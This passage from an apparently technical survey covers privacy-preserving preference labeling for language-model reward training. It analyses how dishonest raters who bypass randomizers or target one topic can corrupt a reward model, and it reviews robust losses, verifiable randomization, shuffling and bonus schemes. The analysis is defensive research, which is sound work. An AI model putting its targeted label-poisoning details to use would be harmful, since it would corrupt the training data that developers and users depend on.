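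However, a program corrupted the labels in this experiment, not dishonest raters. It picked labels at random and made them favor the high-risk response, which was always the wrong one. In effect, the experiment compares two error rates. At ε = 0.5, about 40% of the training labels end up wrong if corruption comes before the privacy step and 44% if it comes after, a difference of about 55 labels. At ε = 1, the figures are 32% and 34%. Zhou and colleagues themselves point out that corruption after privacy produces more wrong labels.

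The experiment therefore supports the arithmetic but is weak evidence of how much real dishonest raters would move a reward model. They might have a larger effect on advice about one kind of investment if they coordinated on it, and almost no effect if they disagreed with each other.

### Training with a squared loss

The usual log loss penalizes a model heavily for giving a low probability to a reported label, and the penalty has no upper limit. One false label on a comparison that the model already gets right can therefore have a large effect. *SquareχPO* replaces this loss with a squared one. The method trains a language model directly on preferences, as DPO does, with a stronger penalty for straying from the starting model. If P is the probability that the model assigns to a preference for A, and z is the report coded as +1 or −1, the loss for one comparison is

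(2P − 1 − c(ε)·z)².

Without a randomizer, c(ε) is 1 and this is four times the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts that never exceeds 1.

The advantage is clearest when the model is confident. Suppose it gives A a 1% chance and a report for A arrives. Compared with the push when A has a 50% chance, the log loss pushes the scores toward A about twice as hard, and the squared loss less than a tenth as hard. Under the squared loss, a false label that contradicts a well-established preference therefore has little influence, but so does an honest label from someone with an unusual opinion.

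The squared loss doesn't remove the extra weight of a report that bypassed the randomizer, since it too multiplies every report by c(ε). The original analysis of *SquareχPO* gave corruption terms of √α before privacy and √(c(ε)·α) after it. Weng and colleagues showed that the same algorithm does better than this, with terms of α and c(ε)·α. For 5% corrupted labels and with constants left out, the terms are:

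| | Before privacy | After privacy, ε = 1 | After privacy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bound | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Sharper bound | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Their proof treats the corrupted labels as honest labels from a slightly different population. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the average corrected label on any comparison differs from the true average by at most 2α if corruption comes first and 2c(ε)·α if it comes second. Standard least-squares theory then gives a squared error of order α² or c(ε)²·α², compared with α or c(ε)·α in the older proof. Weng and colleagues also use known limits for simpler problems to show that no method can improve how these terms depend on α and ε.

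The improvement assumes that each label has the same independent chance α of being corrupted, so false labels can't concentrate on one topic. This is milder than corruption by an adversary who picks its targets. Weng and colleagues say that a comparable guarantee against an adversary who adapts to the data is still an open problem for general reward models. They also leave open whether any such guarantee holds under corruption for the log loss, which includes the maximum-likelihood method that works well when the only noise comes from the randomizer.

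They also extend the squared loss to online training, in which people compare new responses from the model as it learns. The corruption terms are again α and c(ε)·α. So if the share of false labels stays the same, collecting fresh labels throughout training gives a developer no extra protection.

The experiments support the squared loss much less strongly than the theory does. *SquareχPO* compares the squared loss with a log-loss version on the same finance data, with ε = 0.5 and 10% simulated corruption.

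| | Log loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption before privacy | 64.2% | 67.0% |
| Corruption after privacy | 59.8% | 60.0% |

Win rates again fall when corruption comes second, which is the order in which a noncompliant rater does the most damage. The squared loss has an advantage of only 0.2 points in that order. When corruption comes first, its advantage is 2.8 points, which is also small compared with the variation between seeds of what appears to be two to five points.

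Weng and colleagues also tested the squared loss in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment described earlier. It won 61.64% of comparisons with the starting model, against 61.45% for maximum likelihood and 61.95% for the corrected log loss. A collector can therefore probably adopt it as a precaution without losing much when everyone is honest. But the researchers added only the randomizer's flips and no false labels, so they didn't test whether the precaution works.

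### What the guarantees assume

The bounds formally require the corrupted share α to be below one half, but for corruption after privacy they become meaningless well before that, because c(ε)·α grows too large. At ε = 1, raters who bypass the randomizer can reverse even a unanimous preference if they make up 32% of the group, and at ε = 0.5 they need only 20%.

The collector also needs to know α to calculate the bound, even though the training methods run without it. A guarantee requires a maximum for the share of reports that bypass the randomizer, and the two-group designs in the previous section can only give a minimum. α is also a share of labels rather than raters. If 10 of 1,000 raters are dishonest and each submits five times as many labels as the others, they account for almost 5% of the data.

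α can be much higher on one subject than across the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 concern one company's products, and dishonest raters supply 50 of those 1,000 labels. That is 0.05% of the dataset but 5% of the labels about the company. If opinion about its products is evenly split, bypassing the randomizer at ε = 1 shifts the estimate for those 1,000 comparisons by 5.4 points, as in the first example, but barely changes the average over the whole dataset.

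Most of the results also assume the Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't allow preferences to go in circles, though real groups can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *SquareχPO* offers a second version for such cases, which looks for a language model whose answers no alternative would beat more than half the time. Corruption after privacy is still more harmful than corruption before it, by a factor of √c(ε) in the proven bound. Because this version doesn't assume that each response has a single score, its training data must cover a wider range of possible responses.

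Under the Bradley-Terry model, small errors in probability can become large errors in score. If the estimated share of raters who prefer A rises from 50% to 52%, A's lead in score grows by 0.08, but if it rises from 97% to 99%, the lead grows by 1.12. To allow for this, the bounds include a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible scores. For the squared loss, that factor is at least e⁴, or about 55, when scores range from 0 to 2. Multiplying it by a corruption term of 0.05 gives about 2.7, although no model could lose more than 2 points of reward. The bounds therefore indicate how the damage grows as ε falls or α rises, but they can't be used to certify that a particular reward model is safe.

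Limiting the damage also doesn't reveal who caused it. The corrected losses use comparisons and reports without any record of which rater sent each report, and the guarantees hold regardless of which labels are false. A collector could train a reward model that withstands 5% corruption without knowing which raters to stop paying.

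## Enforced randomizers, other places for the noise, and pay

A collector who would rather prevent dishonesty than tolerate it can make raters prove that they used the randomizer, move the noise to a later stage, or pay for careful work. Each remedy works against some kinds of dishonesty and requires one party to trust another.

| Remedy | Noncompliance | Careless clicking | Lying | Trust required |
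|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attestation | Prevents it on unmodified devices | No effect | No effect | Rater trusts the program, collector trusts the device maker |
| Cryptographic proof | Prevents it, except for withheld reports | No effect | No effect | Rater trusts the program |
| Noise after checking | Prevents it | Easier to detect | Easier to detect where answers are known | Rater trusts the collector |
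| Shuffling | Makes it less harmful | Harder to trace | Harder to trace | Rater trusts the shuffler |
| Bonuses | Can encourage it | Discourage it | Discourage it where answers are known | Rater trusts the collector's right answers |

### Proving that the randomizer was used

The software attestation that Cheu and colleagues suggest relies on the rater's device to certify which program it is running. With a cryptographic proof, the collector can check each report even if the rater has rewritten the program.

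Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa (2004), in *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques*, designed such proofs with political polls in mind. A candidate's supporters have a reason to ignore the coin, because their opponents' flipped answers will sometimes count for the candidate while their own never count against. The simplest version uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The sender can't change the contents after sealing, and the recipient can't read them until the sender opens the envelope. For a randomizer that keeps three labels in four (ε of about 1.1), the steps are:

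1. The rater's software seals four numbers in random order, with 1 standing for A and 0 for B. Three of them match the rater's preference and one doesn't.
2. It seals a fifth number, which is 0 if the rater prefers A and 1 if the rater prefers B.
3. It sends all five envelopes with a proof that each contains 0 or 1, and that the first four numbers plus twice the fifth add up to 3.
4. The collector checks the proof and picks one of the first four envelopes at random.
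5. The software opens that envelope, and the number inside is the report.

The total is 3 whichever response the rater prefers, since 3 + 2 × 0 = 3 for A and 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 for B, so the proof doesn't reveal the preference. A rater who sealed four 1s to guarantee a report for A would need a fifth number of −1/2, and the proof would fail. The collector can check the total without opening the envelopes because these commitments can be combined, while sealed, into a commitment to the sum.

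The number of envelopes depends on the odds. For example, eight matching envelopes out of eleven give an ε of 0.98. The rater's privacy doesn't depend on how much computing power the collector has, now or later. Ambainis and colleagues consider this appropriate for answers that could affect someone for decades. The collector's protection is weaker, because a rater who could solve certain very hard mathematical problems could cheat.

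These steps don't stop a rater who prefers A from preparing the envelopes for B, or from choosing at random which to prepare. Ambainis and colleagues say that no protocol can prevent people from giving false inputs or refusing to take part, and that the remedy has to come from incentives.

In *Polling with Physical Envelopes*, Moran and Naor object that people who distrust a pollster have little reason to trust the pollster's software, which even an expert would find hard to check. They propose a scratch card instead, with two rows of two bubbles. In each row, one bubble hides "A" and the other "B". The rater scratches one bubble in each row, and with probability 3/4 at least one of them shows the answer the rater wants. The rater leaves a row showing that answer as it is, scratches the second bubble in the other row, and returns the card. The collector counts the answer in the row with only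 one bubble scratched. If both rows show the unwanted answer, the rater has to return the card anyway, and the collector can't tell whether that happened.

A cheat could throw away a losing card, but the collector would notice it was missing. A quarter of the cards are losing ones, so if no cards go missing by accident, the number of people willing to cheat this way is about four times the number of missing cards. This gives a cheating rate without the second group that most survey designs need.

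Moran and Naor also describe a version with three envelopes that has the opposite weakness. The rater can't bias the result, but the collector can learn the true answer by opening all three envelopes. The rater would then see the broken seals. Moran and Naor found no practical paper method that fully protects both sides, and their proofs suggest that one may not exist. Scratch cards might suit a single sensitive question, but they are a poor fit for a job with hundreds of comparisons.

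### Reports that a rater can withhold

In the five-envelope protocol, a rater can do the digital equivalent of losing a card. The rater's software receives the collector's choice of envelope before it has to open that envelope, so it can stop responding when the report would be unwelcome. Ambainis and colleagues prevent this in a stronger version that uses a technique called oblivious transfer, which lets the collector read one envelope without the rater learning which one.

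A more recent system, Verity, hides the report from the rater by doing the calculation on encrypted data. Sun, Imola and He (2026) report in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* that Verity needs more than 23 minutes of computing on the rater's side and 24 on the collector's for a single yes-or-no answer. At that rate, a thousand labels would take the rater's computer more than two weeks.

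Sun and colleagues propose a scheme that needs less computation and lets raters withhold reports but not alter them. The device first commits to the rater's answer and a random number. The collector replies with another random number, and the two numbers together determine the noise. The device then sends the resulting report with a proof that it followed the rules. The device has to commit first because, if it saw the collector's number beforehand, it could try different numbers until it got the report it wanted, much as a rater could keep clicking on an interface that displays the flipped label. Each participant's part takes less than half a second.

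How much this helps depends on the number of possible answers. Sun and colleagues proved that limiting cheats to withholding reports reduces the worst-case damage by a factor of √k for several common randomizers, where k is the number of categories. That factor would be 10 for a choice among 100 responses. With two answers, the damage still grows with 1/ε, as it does when cheats can send anything.

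The improvement for preference labels is therefore modest. In the earlier example of 1,000 evenly split raters, suppose the 50 who always back A enter A and withhold any report the randomizer turns into B. At ε = 1, the collector's estimate for A averages 54.0%, about halfway between the averages for lying (52.5%) and bypassing the randomizer (55.4%).

But a company that assigns comparisons, unlike a pollster, knows which labels are missing. At ε = 1, these raters would leave 27% of the relevant comparisons blank, and the company could refuse to pay for unfinished work. Ambainis and colleagues accept the simpler protocol for situations like this, where stopping early is easy to detect and punish.

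Kato and colleagues (2021), among others, extended these proofs to more kinds of randomizer in *Preventing Manipulation Attack in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*. Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen (2024), in *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity*, also try to prevent false inputs. In their schemes, a trusted component such as a GPS chip or a smart meter signs the raw data, and the device proves that it randomized the signed value. This takes under two seconds on the participant's device and 5 to 7 milliseconds on the server.

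A signature works for a location or an electricity reading because the component measures those quantities directly. For a preference label, the component could only certify that somebody clicked A. That would stop a program from changing the click afterwards, but it wouldn't stop a person from clicking the response they like less.

### Adding the noise after the checks

If the raters send their true labels, they have no randomizer to ignore, and the collector can test them with fewer known-answer questions (19 instead of 107 in the earlier calculation for ε = 1). But they have to trust the collector with their opinions.

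PrivDPO, the method that Jiang and colleagues developed, works this way. In ordinary DPO, each label moves the model toward the preferred response by a step proportional to ψ, the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite preference. If the model gives the preferred response a 70% chance, ψ is 0.3. If the label were reversed, the step would be −0.7. Someone who could see the step and knew the prompt and responses could work out the label. PrivDPO therefore replaces ψ with one of two other values:

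ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, a step of 0.3 becomes 0.88 with probability 73% and −1.28 with probability 27%, so the average is still 0.3. Reversing the label swaps the two probabilities and leaves the values unchanged. An observer's odds on the label can therefore change by a factor of at most e^ε.

Corrected label flipping produces the same steps. At ε = 1, the loss that Zhou and colleagues use codes a reported A as 1.58 and a reported B as −0.58, and subtracting the model's 70% gives 0.88 and −1.28. The rater's device could therefore flip the label before sending it, and a collector who made one pass through the data with the corrected loss would get an equally good model. Trusting the collector makes the raters easier to check, but it doesn't make PrivDPO's training more accurate.

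The comparison with flipping in Jiang and colleagues' experiments is really a comparison with *uncorrected* flipping. The table adds PrivDPO to the results given earlier for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF:

| Training | Test pairs ranked correctly | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 64.8% | 0.39 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 63.6% | 0.32 |
| Uncorrected flips, ε = 1 | 60.3% | 0.11 |
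| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 59.4% | 0.15 |
| Uncorrected flips, ε = 0.5 | 58.6% | 0.04 |

At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 preferred the PrivDPO model's answers 74.5% of the time over those of the model before preference training, and 48.7% of the time over those of the model trained without privacy. The size of HH-RLHF helps explain this, since its roughly 161,000 comparisons are still worth nearly 10,000 clean ones at ε = 0.5. With a 32-billion-parameter model, PrivDPO ranked 65.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.5% for uncorrected flipping. Most of these results come from a single random seed.

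The guarantee protects raters from people who see the finished model or its intermediate versions. It has two conditions that are easy to break:

- Developers often begin by training the model to imitate the preferred responses, which would reveal the preferences without any noise. Jiang and colleagues train on both responses equally at that stage.
- PrivDPO draws new noise each time it uses a label, so a second pass through the data doubles ε. A label that a device has flipped once can be reused without further loss of privacy.

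Checking the raters can also break the guarantee. If the collector removes people because their true labels disagree with the majority, the final model depends on those labels in a way that PrivDPO's noise doesn't cover. The collector avoids this problem by screening raters only on known-answer questions and leaving those questions out of the training data.

Qi and colleagues add the noise even later, after combining many people's answers. They took 94 questions from the World Values Survey, combined the responses to each question into one answer (usually the median), and randomized that answer before training. A dishonest respondent has little influence, since a single extreme answer barely moves the median of a large group. Respondents also can't bypass the randomizer, because they don't run it themselves.

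Randomized response beat the two other privacy methods in their tests, though its best result with a Qwen model came at ε = 16, where the randomizer changes almost nothing. A second, more informative test measured how closely a model matches the spread of opinion in different countries. The similarity score was 0.69 before training and 0.84 after training without privacy. With randomized response, it was 0.75 at ε = 1 and 0.84 at ε = 5.

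The protection in the World Values Survey tests is weaker than even the smaller values of ε suggest. Each question appears in 20 wordings with the same combined answer. As Qi and colleagues describe it, the randomizer treats each wording as a separate record, so someone who saw all 20 reports could usually recover the answer by taking the most common report. An ε of 1 per record adds up to 20 for the combined answer.

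### Shuffling the reports

Shuffling is a compromise between adding all the noise on the rater's device and trusting the collector. Each device adds a little noise and sends its report to an intermediary, who removes the names, mixes the reports and passes them on. The collector sees how many people chose each answer but not who they were, and the other raters' noise helps hide each person.

Suppose 10,000 people label the same comparison and each device uses ε = 4, which flips only 2% of labels and gives almost no protection by itself. The mixed reports contain about 180 flips in total, and the guarantee against someone who sees only those reports has an ε below 0.5 and a δ of one in a million.

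This also makes noncompliance less harmful. At ε = 4 the noise correction factor is 1.04, so a report that bypasses the randomizer counts only slightly more than an honest one. Getting the same privacy from the devices alone would require an ε of about 0.5, where such a report counts four times as much as an honest one. Cheu and colleagues recommend shuffling, or secure computation divided among several servers, because these methods are more resistant to manipulation.

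But preference data fits this scheme poorly. Most comparisons have only a few labels, and a collector who remembers assigning a comparison to a particular rater can undo the shuffling immediately. Removing the names also prevents the collector from testing individual raters or paying them by results. Bontekoe and colleagues note that verifying reports conflicts with making them impossible to link. Their scheme does both, but it verifies only that each report came from a signed input and a working randomizer, so a careless click would pass.

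### Bonuses for right answers

Liu and colleagues treat annotation as a contract between a company and a rater whose effort the company can't observe. The company announces a base wage and a bonus, and the rater then decides how carefully to work. The company pays the bonus if the rater does well enough on n questions with known answers.

They compare the company's payoff with what it would be if effort were visible. Under a well-designed contract, the shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the uncertainty in the test's verdict, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. They prove that this rate can't be improved in general. Going from 100 questions to about 320 halves the shortfall. The shortfall exists because raters dislike risk, and a careful rater who could fail through bad luck wants higher pay to make up for it. If raters cared only about their average pay,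 one question would be enough.

A randomizer adds more bad luck. Liu and colleagues didn't study randomized labels, but the effect on pay is easy to calculate. Suppose a rater earns a bonus of b for each report that matches a known answer. A careful rater with accuracy a can expect to earn more than a careless one by

b·(a − 1/2) / c(ε)

per question. For an accuracy of 80% and a bonus of $1, the difference is 30 cents without a randomizer and 14 cents at ε = 1.

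The collector could restore the difference by paying on the corrected score. At ε = 1, a match would earn $1.58 and a mismatch would cost the rater 58 cents. Careful work would again earn an average of 80 cents per question, and careless work 50 cents. But over 100 questions, the standard deviation of a careful rater's bonus would rise from $4 to more than $10. Few people would accept a job that fined them for the randomizer's flips.

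Paying raters a single bonus for passing a longer test avoids the fines. With 107 questions at ε = 1, a careful rater passes 95% of the time and a careless one 10%, so careful work raises the expected payment by 85% of the bonus.

Paying for matches also rewards careful raters for skipping the randomizer. At ε = 1, a careful rater who skips it matches 80% of the known answers instead of 64%. With a $1 bonus per match, skipping it earns an average of 16 cents more per question, slightly more than the 14 cents gained by judging the responses at all. The rater gives up some privacy, but many people would probably not mind on a question about which summary is clearer. Bonuses of this kind therefore need an enforced randomizer, or careful raters will stop complying.

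Bonuses also do little about selective lying, since a rater who lies only about one company's products can usually still pass the test.

The payments can also reveal information. A bonus calculated from randomized reports reveals nothing beyond the reports themselves. But if the collector calculates it from the true labels, anyone who sees the payslip learns something the randomizer was supposed to hide.

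### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports relate to other people's, so it doesn't need known answers. In the simplest form, a rater earns a bonus whenever their report matches another rater's on the same comparison.

Two noisy labels now enter each payment. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the chance that two reports agree is one half plus half the average of their product. Each randomizer divides the average of its own label by c(ε), so two independent ones divide the average product by c(ε)². If the other rater is careful, the advantage of being careful too is

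b·(2a − 1)² / (2c(ε)²).

For an accuracy of 80% and a bonus of $1, the expected advantage of careful work per question is:

| Privacy parameter ε | Matching a known answer | Matching another rater |
|---|---|---|
| No randomizer | 30 cents | 18 cents |
| 2 | 23 cents | 10 cents |
| 1 | 14 cents | 4 cents |
| 0.5 | 7 cents | 1 cent |

If judging a comparison properly takes 10 cents' worth of effort, the bonus for agreement must be at least 56 cents without a randomizer, $2.60 at ε = 1 and $9.26 at ε = 0.5. The collector can pay this bonus on every comparison that two people label, whereas known-answer questions make up only a fraction of the work. But at ε = 0.5, the payments would depend almost entirely on luck.

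On questions of taste, paying for agreement can lead honest raters to lie. If 70% of raters prefer the cautious answer about retirement savings, someone who prefers the risky one would earn 40 cents more per dollar of bonus by entering the cautious one. At ε = 1, the randomizer reduces this gain to about 9 cents, and it reduces the reward for effort by the same proportion. The collector could pay more for agreement on the less popular answer, but would have to know roughly how unpopular it is. Paying more also works only if people's own tastes affect their guesses about everyone else's.

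Raters can also agree without doing any work, for example by always choosing the longer response or copying from the same chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues studied such "cheap signals" and measured how much workers' answers agree beyond what a chatbot's own labels would predict. A randomizer would also make that remaining agreement harder to measure.

### Raters who value their privacy

These calculations assume that raters care about money and effort but not about who learns their opinions. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) studies people who also value privacy and whose answers nobody can check. Its method pays for agreement and adds noise to the published result. Under certain assumptions about how people value privacy, the total cost of the survey falls toward zero as the number of participants grows, because each person's answer has less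 effect on what others can see. However, the method protects people from those who see the published estimate and the other participants' payments, while randomized response must also hide each answer from the collector.

When each label carries its own noise, very strong privacy can cost more than moderate privacy. Suppose raters charge in proportion to ε, at $1 per label for an ε of 1. A label at ε = 0.5 costs 50 cents, but the collector needs nearly 17 of them, which cost $8.34, to learn as much as from one clean label. The same information costs $4.68 at ε = 1, $3.43 at ε = 2.2 and $4.30 at ε = 4. The cheapest ε is around 2.2, and would be higher if the collector also paid for the raters' time. Real people may not set prices this way, but when ε is small, the information in a label falls with the square of ε, so prices would have to fall just as quickly to make very noisy labels a bargain.

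People who don't trust the official randomizer may add noise of their own. *Privacy Games* (Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan, 2014) analyzes a game in which one player offers another a gift that only one type of person would like, hoping to learn the other's type. The second player's best strategy under some payment rules is to randomize, much as in randomized response, though under others it can be completely predictable. A rater who privately flipped labels at ε = 1 before an official randomizer did the same would leave the collector with 21% of the original signal, and the collector would correct for only one of the two rounds.

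Other raters may care less about privacy than about influencing the model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, without a randomizer. They show that even one strategic rater can pull existing training methods arbitrarily far from what benefits raters as a whole. They also prove that any method that makes lying pointless must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. As a compromise, they propose a method that estimates each rater's preferences separately and combines the estimates with a cautious form of median, so that raters gain little by lying when there are many raters and plenty of labels. With randomized labels at ε = 1, each estimate would need almost five times as many labels for the same accuracy, and each extra label would weaken the privacy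 of the rater who supplied it.
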